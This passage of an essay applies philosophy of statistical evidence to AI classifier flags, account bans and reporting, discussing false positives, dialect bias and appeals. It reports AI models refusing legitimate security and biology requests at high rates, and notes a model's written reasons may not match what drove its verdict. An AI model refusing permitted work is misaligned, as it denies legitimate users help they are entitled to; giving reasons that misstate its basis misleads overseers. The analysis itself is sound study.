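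One difficulty is that "needs explaining" is vague. Smith's standard depends on people agreeing about which errors need an explanation, and Enoch and colleagues think this is at least as mysterious as the puzzle it is supposed to solve. The other difficulty is about what a defendant can reasonably ask for, since an innocent man in prison is no better off because the error that put him there has an explanation. Evidence can also provide normic support for guilt when the probability of guilt is fairly low, so a court applying only Smith's standard could convict on a mediocre witness's testimony and acquit on much stronger statistics.

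Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that legal proof requires knowledge. Jurors in a criminal trial must know that the defendant is guilty. In a civil trial, they need only know that he is probably liable, since on her view people can know probabilities as well as plain facts. Knowing something means ruling out the relevant alternatives to it. A witness can know that a bus was blue without ruling out that somebody repainted a grey one overnight, as long as nothing suggests this happened. In John's case, the possibility that he is one of the ten ticket-holders is relevant, and the attendance figures can't rule it out. Georgi Gardiner defends a similar account, on which the evidence must eliminate certain possibilities of error.

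Moss's account depends heavily on which alternatives count as relevant. If a witness is wrong 30% of the time, the possibility that she is wrong today seems at least as relevant as the 1% chance that John paid. Moss needs a reason to dismiss the first possibility but not the second, beyond the fact that we feel differently about the two cases. Her account also has the odd consequence that jurors who convict an innocent man on overwhelming but fabricated evidence haven't met the standard of proof, even if they did everything right, because nobody can know something false.

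Lara Buchak argued in 2014 that blaming someone requires believing that they did it, and that a high degree of confidence is not the same as belief. Suppose your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You should be about 91% confident that Jake took it, but you would be wrong to blame him. If a friend told you that she saw him take it, you could blame him, even if her word left you less than 91% confident.

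Buchak's distinction fits the Massachusetts court's demand for "actual belief" well. Wright, an American legal scholar, reads the standard of proof similarly and holds that no statistical probability is enough without a belief in the facts. But a court can order a bus company to pay for a damaged car without blaming anybody. If it is blame that requires belief, the argument applies to criminal convictions and other sanctions that express condemnation, but has little bearing on the Blue Bus case. It also doesn't explain why a witness can justify a belief when statistics can't. For that, Buchak would need something like one of the other accounts.

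### The case for convicting on statistics

Legal probabilists hold that the standard of proof is a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the modern version to papers by John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969, which used decision theory to model verdicts. A probabilist who sets the civil standard at 50% and the criminal standard at, say, 95% seems committed to making Blue pay and to convicting Nesson's prisoners and John. Some accept this. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), by the legal scholar Sam Fox Krauss, argues that statistics alone should be enough for both criminal conviction and civil liability.

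Frederick Schauer, a legal theorist, argued that all evidence is probabilistic. If a witness is right 70% of the time, about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue belong to another company, so a court that trusts her is also judging this bus by what is true of most buses in a group. Nesson's prisoners feel different partly because the 4% risk of convicting the wrong man is stated openly. Shaviro observes in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that a conviction on eyewitness testimony also carries a risk, which is only harder to calculate, and that difficulty doesn't make the risk more acceptable.

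Schauer's argument shows that a court can't reject evidence merely for being probabilistic, but not that all probabilistic evidence is alike. The 70% witness and the 70% market share both leave a 30% chance of error, but only the witness's report depends on which bus was there.

Probabilists need to explain why so many people share the intuition. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman suggested in 1987 that it comes from cognitive biases. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) also defend probabilism against these cases, and they question whether an intuition about what to believe of John can settle what a court should do. The experiments give some support to the bias explanation. Liability verdicts rose from 25% to 47% because the innocent scenario had become harder to imagine, which isn't obviously relevant to justice. But Wells's participants understood the probabilities well enough, so simply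 ignoring base rates can't explain their verdicts.

Enoch and colleagues devised the sensitivity account, but one of their thought experiments supports the probabilists. Suppose you must choose the criminal justice system your children will live under. System A convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge. System B doesn't require this, but it convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues call choosing System A fetishism, because it exposes your children to a greater risk of wrongful conviction for the sake of a philosophical nicety. They keep sensitivity in the law for a practical reason, since someone who will be punished whatever he does has no reason to obey. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, by Enoch and co-authors, repeats the charge of "knowledge-fetishism", which also applies to safety, normic support and knowledge if their defenders want courts to accept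 more errors.

This seems right, but the choice between the two systems assumes that the extra accuracy is real. In practice, someone has to estimate the probability and may do it badly. *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* (2023) discusses this problem. The standard cases leave no room for dispute about the right probabilistic reasoning, but a real juror has to consider whether the statistic fits the case. Blue may own 80% of the buses but employ better drivers, or run few of its buses at night. If so, 80% is the wrong figure for an accident at one in the morning. The juror may also wonder why a plaintiff has no evidence except market share. A juror who refuses to rely on the 80% may therefore be reasoning well about probability, with a lower figure in mind. This can't explain every refusal, because the probabilities Wells's participants reported were well above 50%.

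Lewis Ross has made the most sustained recent defence of statistical evidence. In *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021), he objects that Smith and several others apply rules for individual inquirers to courts. An individual who isn't sure whether John paid can suspend judgement, but a court has to decide, and deciding for one side harms the other.

The drawback of requiring individualised evidence is easiest to see in civil cases. In a later paper, Ross defends making the company pay in the Blue Bus case, a position he calls "heretical" among philosophers. A similar problem arose in the United States, where the drug DES harmed daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy. Decades later, many of the daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that each manufacturer could be made to pay in proportion to its market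 share. If the court had insisted on individualised evidence, those women would have got nothing. But every manufacturer had sold a harmful product, so a company that paid for the wrong woman's injury was hardly innocent, unlike the 499 people who bought tickets to Cohen's rodeo.

### DNA database matches

Police sometimes have no suspect until they compare DNA from a crime scene with a database and find one match. Courts allow convictions on such a match with little or no other evidence. England's Court of Appeal held in 2015 that when an offender leaves DNA during a crime, a very strong match can be enough by itself to put the case to a jury. The strength of the match is a statistic, the chance that an unrelated person would have the same profile. Probabilists see this as a sign that courts will convict on statistics once the probability is high enough. According to Ross, some of their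 opponents make an exception for evidence with a minuscule chance of error.

The probability of guilt after a DNA match may be lower than it looks. Suppose that 30 million men could have committed a crime, and that one unrelated person in a billion shares the profile. We should then expect 0.03 innocent men to match, so on the match alone, the probability that a matching man is the culprit is 1 / 1.03, or about 97%. That is slightly less than the 99% probability that John is a gatecrasher. A court that would convict on the DNA and acquit John can't be going by a probability threshold, unless it has committed the prosecutor's fallacy and misread the one in a billion as the chance that the man is innocent. That fallacy may well be part of why DNA evidence feels so conclusive.

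Thomson's account and sensitivity handle the case more easily. The culprit's body left the DNA, and if the matching man hadn't been there, the lab would almost certainly not have matched him. Enoch and colleagues cite this as a point in favour of sensitivity. Normic support has more trouble, because in a large enough population two people will sometimes share a partial profile even when nothing has gone wrong. If the mistaken match needs no explanation, a court applying Smith's standard would have to acquit. Smith allows that his standard may require changes to some legal practice.

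Low error rates matter whatever else is required. Suppose the sample has degraded, so one man in a million shares the partial profile. About 30 innocent men would match as well as the culprit, and the probability that a given matching man is guilty would be about 3%. The culprit's DNA would still have the right causal link to the crime, and the lab would still almost certainly not have matched him had he been innocent. But a court with no other evidence couldn't tell him apart from the 30 innocent men.

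## Is a classifier flag naked statistical evidence?

Whether a flag is more like the gatecrasher statistics or a witness's report depends on what set it off and what the company concludes from it. For example, the network manager's message was flagged when she asked how an attacker would get past a router's login page. The company could conclude that the text belongs to the category "network attacks". It could also conclude that she broke a rule, which may depend on whether she is responsible for the router and whether she typed the message. Or it could conclude that she intends to break into somebody's network, which is a claim about her state of mind.

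A classifier scores text, so its flag directly supports only a conclusion about the text. Suppose that 95% of flagged messages belong to the category the classifier is meant to detect, that 60% of the people who write such messages are breaking a rule, and that 20% of those rule-breakers intend harm. If none of the other flagged users broke a rule or intends harm, a flagged user has a 57% chance of having broken a rule and an 11% chance of intending harm. A perfect classifier of text would raise these figures only to 60% and 12%. A ban for misuse normally rests on the claim that the user broke a rule, while a report to the police about planned violence rests on a claim about what the user intends.

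### Matches with known images

An exact hash match relies on a judgement that a person has already made. *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a decision by the Eleventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, describes Google's process. A trained reviewer looks at an image and classifies it as child sexual abuse material, and Google stores the image's hash. Changing the image in any way changes the hash, so a file in another account with the same hash is the same file. The court held that the match counted as a search by Google, and that the police could therefore open Brillhart's file without a warrant.

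Reviewers apparently make very few mistakes. The moderation company Concentrix audited 538,922 images and videos on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) hash list and confirmed all but about 50 (99.99%) as abuse material, according to NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images*.

On all the philosophers' accounts, such a match is good evidence about the file, because the file caused the match, a different file would not have matched, and a false match would need an explanation, such as a reviewer's mistake.

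A match does not by itself show who uploaded the file. Brillhart shared an apartment with a man who had a conviction for possessing abuse images, and he claimed that this roommate had framed him. If that were true, Google would have found the same match. The prosecution needed other evidence, such as a memory card from his bedroom that held both selfies and abuse images. The jury convicted him. How sensitive a match is to the account holder's guilt therefore depends on the household. If an account holder who lives alone were innocent, probably nobody would have uploaded the file.

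Some tools look for similar files as well as identical ones. Google's tool for videos flags any video that contains part of a known one or a slightly altered version. In the case behind the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), Google sent 19 reports about one user without anybody there looking at his files. Appeals courts disagree even about exact matches. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits let the police open a matching file without a warrant, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth don't. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had extended this permission to inexact matches, and it declined to do so. These rulings are about privacy rather than proof, but they depend partly on whether a match is as good as a person having looked at the file.

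Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. Unlike the hash matches, those 2,018 flags did not rest on an earlier judgement about the image. Even a correct classification can be weak evidence about the person. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) points out that many reports concern technical violations of the law, such as teenagers' sexting, which need not involve actual harm to a minor.

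### Flags on what the user wrote

On Thomson's account, a classifier flag is individualised evidence because the user's words caused it, just as a particular bus left the tyre tracks in Wells's experiment. The flag would not exist if the user had asked for a recipe instead, whereas Blue's market share would have been 80% whichever bus caused the accident.

A reviewer's screen could present the same flag as "94% of messages with this score are violations" or as "violation detected". The mock jurors in the bus experiments were more willing to act on a stated conclusion, even one from a computer, than on a bare proportion. Reviewers may therefore be quicker to ban a user when the screen shows a conclusion instead of a percentage, although the evidence is the same.

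Whether a content flag is sensitive to guilt depends on who the user is. Suppose a man with no connection to network security asks about the router because he wants to break into it. If he were innocent, he probably would never have asked, so the flag is sensitive to his guilt. A security consultant who is also planning a break-in might ask the same question. If she were innocent, she would probably have asked it anyway for a client, and the classifier would still have flagged her. The flag is therefore insensitive, even though she is guilty. The same is true for a novelist who is planning a poisoning, if she would have needed the details for her book anyway.

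Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, raise a related objection to sensitivity and Thomson's account. If a witness is mistaken, her testimony has no causal link to the defendant's guilt and isn't sensitive to it. A judge would therefore have to know whether the defendant was guilty before knowing whether the evidence was individualised. Enoch and colleagues' exception for misleading evidence may answer this objection for witnesses, but it doesn't help with the consultant, because the flag on her account isn't misleading.

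Whether a flag normically supports the claim that a user broke a rule depends on the kind of message. If a flagged question about routers turns out to come from a network manager, her innocence needs no further explanation, since asking about routers is part of her job, so the flag doesn't normically support the claim. If a user gives his neighbour's address and asks which poison a doctor would miss, his innocence would need an explanation.

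A flag can also have normic support when the system that produced it is very inaccurate. In March 2021, Twitter's software suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis". TSPA, a professional association for people who enforce the rules of online services, describes this as a bug. A moderator who saw only that the system had flagged an account could reasonably have thought that a mistake would need an explanation. The bug was the explanation, and all of these flags were wrong.

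The safety condition and Moss's account are stricter about content flags. At 8% precision, any given ban could easily be a mistake, so the ban isn't safe. On Moss's account, the possibility that the user is a novelist or researcher is plainly relevant, and the flag can't rule it out when the novelist and the attacker would type the same thing.

### Patterns over months of use

OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several of them. Whether such a pattern is individualised evidence depends on how the company uses it. Schmidt and colleagues compare two ways of predicting whether a convicted man will reoffend. COMPAS, a program that American courts use in sentencing, takes 137 pieces of information about him and estimates how likely people with similar features are to reoffend. His mother predicts that he will because she has watched him take harder drugs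 and get into more trouble with the law for several years. If he suddenly stopped, there would have to be a reason, such as a religious conversion, so her testimony gives normic support to the prediction. The COMPAS score does not, because if he never reoffended, nothing would need explaining.

The contrast is less sharp than Schmidt and colleagues suggest, because the mother presumably also relies on a generalisation about what happens to people who take harder drugs. But it is useful for flags, because a provider could use the same months of data in either way. It could compare an account's message volume, hours of use and share of security questions with those of accounts it has already banned, which is how COMPAS works. Or it could describe what the user did. For example, he might have asked in March when his neighbour leaves for work, in April how much of a drug is fatal, and in May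 how long the drug stays detectable. An innocent person could have sent any one of these messages, but an innocent explanation for all three would have to be fairly elaborate.

Adding up flags doesn't produce a pattern of this kind, because the recruiter's resumes would have triggered them whether or not the recruiter planned to attack anyone. A pattern helps separate guilty users from innocent ones only if an innocent person in the same line of work would be unlikely to produce it.

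### Signals about who the user is

A user's location, device, predicted age or link to a banned account may trigger a flag whatever she types. Such a flag is the closest parallel to the gatecrashers. Suppose 95% of the accounts opened at an internet café are fraudulent, and a company bans them all for that reason. One customer opened hers to write a job application. Her presence in the café neither caused a fraud nor resulted from one, and the company would have had the same evidence whatever she did there. Her innocence needs no explanation either, because one account in twenty is honest. None of the theories of statistical evidence would allow the company to ban her on this basis.

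The same signal can be good evidence for a different charge. If a company doesn't serve a country, a connection from that country is a trace of the violation itself. A shared laptop is weak evidence that a banned fraudster's brother is also a fraudster, but better evidence that the fraudster has come back under a new name. The brother would leave the same trace, though, by opening his own account. If a program estimates from a user's writing that she is a minor, an adult would probably have received a different estimate, so the result is some evidence of her age but no evidence that she is misusing the service.

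A content classifier can also contain a hidden profile signal. TSPA gives the example of a spam filter that learns to recognise the format of the biggest spammer's email addresses. It catches spam, but it may also flag an innocent person with a similar address. Programs that estimate whether a student used AI to write an essay seem to have this problem. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, reports that these tools misread international students more than any other group. The score is supposed to be about the essay, but it partly reflects who the student is. A company therefore has to test what affects a classifier's score before it can treat a flag as evidence of what a user did.

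### Pattern-matching or an unreliable witness?

One argument that every flag is naked statistical evidence starts from how classifiers work. Developers train a classifier on messages that other people wrote, and its score reflects how closely a new message resembles the ones they labelled as violations. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) describe automated speech filtering as probabilistic decision-making for a similar reason. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, sets out the argument in detail, though he doesn't accept it. A language model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because those words usually come next in its training data, not because it stands in the right causal relation to the landing. By the same reasoning, a flag shows what is true of many people like the user, not that it is true of her.

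Chiao replies, much as Schauer did, that human judgement relies on generalisations too. A judge who refuses bail because the defendant takes drugs and has no steady job is generalising about such defendants, usually without having tested the generalisation. This reply seems right. The argument Chiao is answering also has a further problem, because a classifier trained on other people's data still takes this user's own message as its input.

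Chiao would also replace the counterfactual test with a measure of how well a method separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases. The result depends on who counts as a suspect. In his version of the prison yard, 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked the guard. If only the prisoners are suspects, "he was in the yard" doesn't help separate the guilty from the innocent. But if the suspects also include 9,900 people in the nearby town, the same test clears all but one of the 9,901 innocent people.

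How much a flag raises the odds of misuse can depend on the user's occupation. Suppose that 20,000 of the example service's users work in security and receive 9,000 of the 9,999 false flags. The classifier then flags 45% of innocent security workers, but only 0.01% of other innocent users. If the detection rate is 90% in both groups, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 2 for a security worker and by 9,000 for anyone else. The overall false positive rate of 0.1% does not show this difference, and the company may not know which group a user belongs to.

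On the opposing view, a flag is like a report from an unreliable witness. Courts hear fallible witnesses, so it would be odd to ignore a classifier merely because it makes mistakes. Chiao suggests that speed cameras could become reliable enough to justify automatic tickets. But a speed camera measures what the law forbids, while a content classifier measures only words. It is more like a witness who overheard one sentence through a wall and, even if she heard it perfectly, may not know whether it came from a rehearsal.

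Lawyers can also question a witness. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) argues for similar testing of software that produces evidence, partly because statistical models often fail outside the domain they were built on. A banned user usually can't test the classifier and may not even know there was one.

Comparing a content flag to a witness is more convincing than comparing it to market share. But the witness comparison only supports treating a flag as evidence, since a court can hear a witness and still find her testimony insufficient. A witness who was right about 8% of the people she accused would persuade nobody. HEPI similarly holds that an AI detector's score can justify a closer look but never a verdict.

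### When a person reads the conversation

A reviewer who reads the conversation has evidence that the score leaves out. She may find that a question about a router followed a message about the user's own company network, or that a violent scene is from a novel. Details like these can confirm or rule out innocent explanations, and a flag without them is incomplete evidence that the user broke a rule.

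The flag can also influence how a reviewer reads the conversation. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem among university staff who check essays that an AI detector has flagged. Staff look for supposed signs of AI writing, such as formulaic prose or semicolons, and treat what they find as confirmation. But people write like that too, so staff were likely to find these signs whoever wrote the essay. Similarly, a reviewer who already suspects a user of planning a poisoning could treat a question about how quickly a medicine works as confirmation. What she finds adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to find it in an innocent user's conversation than in a guilty user's.

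Bassett and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify a detector's result in practice, because no outside evidence can settle whether AI wrote the essay. Flags on chatbot conversations can be partly verified. A reviewer can see whether a user asked for bomb-making instructions, but it is much harder to tell whether he meant to use them, and the text may not show whether he or his roommate was typing.

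### When a language model writes out its reasons

OpenAI's detection tools include reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem step by step before answering. Suppose one reviews a flagged conversation and reports that the user gave a neighbour's address in message 9, asked about undetectable poisons in message 14, and said in message 15 that this wasn't for a story. Those messages are individualised evidence, and anybody with access to the conversation can check them. They would be equally good evidence if a person had pointed them out. A report that "the language is consistent with planning an attack" only puts the score into words and gives a reader nothing to check. TSPA makes a similar point about death threats. Police can do much more with a list of specific behaviours than with a score above a threshold.

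The reasons a model writes for its verdict may not be the ones that produced it. For example, a model might flag a conversation because of the user's dialect and then cite a particular message as the reason. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses the view that when the state uses coercive power against people, they have a right to an explanation that bears some relation to how the authorities reached the decision.

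A company can test for this by deleting message 14 and running the review again, which a court cannot do with a witness. If the verdict stays the same, either message 14 played no part or the other messages were enough. The company can also add innocent context, such as an earlier message with a draft chapter, and see whether the verdict changes. These tests show what the verdict depends on, but a verdict that passes them all could still be wrong about the user.

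The company also shouldn't treat the model's review as an independent second opinion. Bassett and colleagues warn against running an essay through several detectors, because tools with shared flaws can agree and still be wrong. A Claude model that reviewed flags from Anthropic's classifiers would probably have the same problem.

A model's reasons would be most useful if they compared the possible explanations. Schmidt and colleagues argue that evidence normally supports whatever explains it best. Their example is Martell Chubbs, whom a California court convicted of a 1977 murder after a database search linked him to DNA from the scene. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it matched by coincidence. Schmidt and colleagues say his guilt is the best explanation because otherwise two unrelated chains of events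 would have had to produce the same DNA profile.

But this must depend on probability. A laboratory had earlier put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, as with a degraded sample, coincidence would be the better explanation for nearly all the matching men in a large population.

The same comparison works for conversations. A model's recommendation to ban a user for the messages about the neighbour could include the argument that a novelist would be unlikely to give a real address and then deny writing a story. A recommendation based only on the router question would have no such argument, because a network manager doing her job is at least as likely to ask that question as an attacker is.

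## Is it unfair to sanction someone on a flag?

### Judging people by what others did

A flag can be evidence about the user herself and still be unfair to ban her on. One complaint is that companies should judge people on their own conduct, not on what similar people do. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) records how lay people reacted to computer decisions such as refused loans. Many objected to using statistics to judge people at all. One participant thought it unfair to compare an applicant with others because "he isn't the same person". Some were more comfortable with predictions based on the applicant's own past.

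If the complaint is against all generalisations, it goes too far, because human reviewers generalise too, as Schauer and Chiao point out. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes individualisation as a matter of information, in which the decision-maker has to consider the whole of someone's circumstances. On that view, a language model that read three months of a user's conversations would treat them more individually than a reviewer who spent one minute on one message. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all automated judgement, but it does little to defend banning on a flag alone, because a flag may rest on a single message and some of what matters isn't in the conversation at all. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) supports keeping a person involved because they can look at information the algorithm does not consider.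 For example, a reviewer could ask the recruiter what the resumes were for.

Other philosophers think the right to be treated as an individual is compatible with generalising. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) says it means respecting people's autonomy. Jorgensen, writing about criminal law, sees it as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, which requires that citizens can anticipate which facts about them the authorities will use as predictors and can choose to avoid those predictors.

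Jorgensen's test works well for flags. A man who asks for bomb-making instructions can expect trouble and can easily avoid it. The recruiter probably didn't foresee that pasting in resumes would look like an attack. The network manager might foresee a flag, but she could avoid it only by not using the chatbot for her job.

Sabera's *Beyond "Fairness"* builds on Jorgensen's work and argues that predictive punishment would be unacceptable even if the predictions were more accurate or fairer, because punishment must be deserved. This counts against banning someone for what he might do, but not against banning him for something he has done.

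### Errors that fall on the same people

Mistakes would be easier to accept if they fell on users at random. In the version of the example service where security workers receive 9,000 of the 9,999 false flags, they are only 0.2% of users. If the company banned everyone it flagged, they would be 90% of the innocent people banned.

The best measurements for security workers cover chatbot refusals rather than account flags. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending live computer systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused or deflected 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the others. It was highest, at 43.8%, for requests for help making a system harder to attack.

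An innocent user's explanation can count against her. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop may be chance, since a model can answer on a second try what it refused on the first. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models refuse these requests more often because attackers often make the same claims falsely. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that models also refused more often when users stated that they were Black, and less often when users only wrote in a dialect.

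Dialect causes false flags in some classifiers. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests for images in each of five English dialects, then ran the requests through several filters, including an open-source classifier called NSFW-T and OpenAI's Moderation API.

| English variety | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless requests flagged by OpenAI | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI |
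|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

The filter NSFW-T scored a request for a picture of a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English and 0.92 in African American English. A version with random typos that changed the text by a similar amount scored 0.04, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not to unfamiliar spelling. OpenAI's filter shows almost no such gap for harmless requests, though it misses slightly more harmful ones in most of the dialects tested. No native speakers checked the dialect versions, so the figures may not hold for how people write.

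A gap between groups can also come from which sentences the testers chose. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hate speech, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, GLM's excess error rate for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. So the model was reacting mostly to particular words, but people who use those words can still be wrongly flagged.

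False positive rates alone can make the worst-served group look well treated. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. One of the stronger systems wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless sentences in English and 20% in Hindi written in Latin script, but it missed 9% of the hateful statements in English and 77% in Hindi. Small tests also exaggerate gaps between languages. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show a gap of about nine points between the best and the worst.

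Evidence about other groups is thinner. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, describes complaints in April 2026 that Claude refused Russian prompts and flagged structural biology work and cybersecurity teaching material. Complaints show that mistakes happen but not how often. In June, the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 had refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions set by the testing company Vals AI. Anthropic knew that its biology classifier would frustrate legitimate users, but released the model anyway rather than delay it by weeks or months.

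The best reply is that unequal error rates don't prove unfair treatment. Security workers ask the same questions as attackers, so any classifier that catches attackers will flag security workers more often than other users. Making a classifier more lenient can also hurt the group the change is meant to help. Sabadin and colleagues point out that lowering a system's sensitivity to avoid wrongly flagging speakers of a dialect also reduces those speakers' protection from abuse.

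This argument justifies some inconvenience, particularly if people can get around it. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser limits, though it warns that approved users may still run into blocks. But the argument is a weak defence of bans, because a company that can spare most innocent security workers by reading their conversations has no good reason to make them bear nine-tenths of the mistakes.

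The reply fails for dialect, which has nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. Companies can also fix this bias. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter on standard English only, its false positive rate for dialects differed from its rate for standard English by 11.5 points on average. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, the difference was about 0.1 points. The test used the same kind of rewritten requests as the training, so the filter would probably do worse on real dialect. OpenAI also reported a benefit from adding 69,000 artificial examples to reduce bias in an earlier moderation model. Bias decreased somewhat, and the model's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

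### Seeing and answering the evidence

Even if only 1% of a company's bans were mistakes, each wrongly banned person could still complain that she had no chance to answer. Her answer might have corrected the mistake, because users often know things the company doesn't, such as what their job is. But a company that sanctions someone without hearing her also treats her as a risk to manage rather than a person who can explain herself. That seems wrong even if her explanation would not have changed the decision.

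In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a paying customer describes using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to write commands for moving servers. OpenAI deactivated the account over a safety violation, and the message contained no link for appeals. The customer could only guess that the commands had looked suspicious. Ten days after the ban, the customer was still waiting and reported that work had stopped. The thread gives only the customer's account of events.

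Companies have a serious reason for secrecy. Someone who means harm and learns which message was flagged can word the next one differently. Anthropic says that sophisticated misusers already disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research.

How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what the company discloses. Blocking a message on the spot already shows an attacker roughly where the line is. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped downgrading users secretly, now shows them every downgrade, and gives developers a reason when it refuses their requests. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it adapted the classifiers to new threats (Fortune, 2026).

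A company can tell a banned user which rule she broke and quote her own messages without revealing much more than a block does. Explaining how it linked her account to others or saw through a false location would give away far more about how it detects misuse. The argument for secrecy therefore justifies hiding detection methods, but usually not what the company thinks the user did. However, if warning the user would put somebody in danger, such as a child living with the suspect, the company may have to wait.

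### What victims can claim

Misuse has victims, so fairness to users isn't the only concern. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report describes cases from the previous nine months and tries to estimate how much more harm the misusers did with AI than they could have done without it. It finds that attackers can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. A company that leaves a dangerous account open is supplying the attacker with a tool, so it isn't just a bystander.

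Missed misuse also harms some groups more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. If the test images are typical, Black children are less protected. Raising the threshold to spare innocent parents would lower all these rates.

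If the example service banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about 11 innocent people for every misuser it stopped. If its only alternative is to do nothing, banning them all does less harm overall when stopping one misuser prevents more than 11 times the harm that a mistaken ban causes. That is easily true for someone building a biological weapon, but probably not for someone writing fake product reviews. Anthropic reasoned this way when it blocked almost all biology questions, but its innocent users lost only the stronger model's answers and kept their accounts.

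Companies can instead restrict an account as soon as a classifier flags it and then have someone read the conversation. Victims are as safe during the review as they would be after a ban, so protecting them is a reason to act quickly, but not to make the decision final without review. A company that skips the review saves only the reviewers' time.

A ban also protects victims only as far as it stops the misuser. Attackers can switch to models without safeguards, as Campbell and colleagues note, or come back under another name. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher who used American servers and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from an unsupported region. Anthropic didn't know whether he and the others it blocked were trying to make a weapon, but it had evidence beyond their questions, because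 they had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Hiding a location is weak evidence by itself, since a harmless scientist in a country without access would do the same, but hiding the purpose of the work is harder to explain.

### Choosing one's customers

Perhaps these fairness concerns don't matter much, because an AI company is not a court. A bookseller can ask a customer to leave without proving anything, and the customer can go to another shop. Users also accept the company's terms when they sign up. Some banned users find alternatives. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security worker describes losing Claude's chat service and developer access, and being unable to sign up again with the same phone number. The rest of the title describes the alternatives as better and cheaper.

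Businesses can find it much harder to leave. When Anthropic cut off Belo, Belo's staff lost their past conversations and the connections they had built between Claude and their other software. Tom's Hardware reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours, following a public outcry, and that other users complained of waiting months for a reply to the same form. According to Index.vn, Anthropic apologised and called the detection a false positive. Belo had been preparing to move to OpenAI's Codex, but its chief executive said switching models is not straightforward.

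A banned user may lose her own work, whereas a customer barred from a bookshop keeps the books she has bought. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports from November of closed accounts, some of them $200-a-month subscriptions. Some users said they could no longer reach their saved chats and memories. The more a service encourages people to store their work with it, the weaker the comparison with a shop becomes. Firms can reduce the risk by using two providers, but that costs money, and they would still lose whatever they had stored with a provider that banned them by mistake.

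A company's freedom to choose its customers also doesn't make every reason for refusing them acceptable. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the subscriber lost the service over something they hadn't chosen, and people would expect a shop that did the same to justify itself.

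Unlike a shop that simply stops serving a customer, a company that bans someone for "Cyber Abuse" is also accusing her of it. A company's freedom to choose its customers doesn't justify a mistaken report to the police, because the company can stop serving someone without reporting her.

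## How does punishing on flags change what users and providers do?

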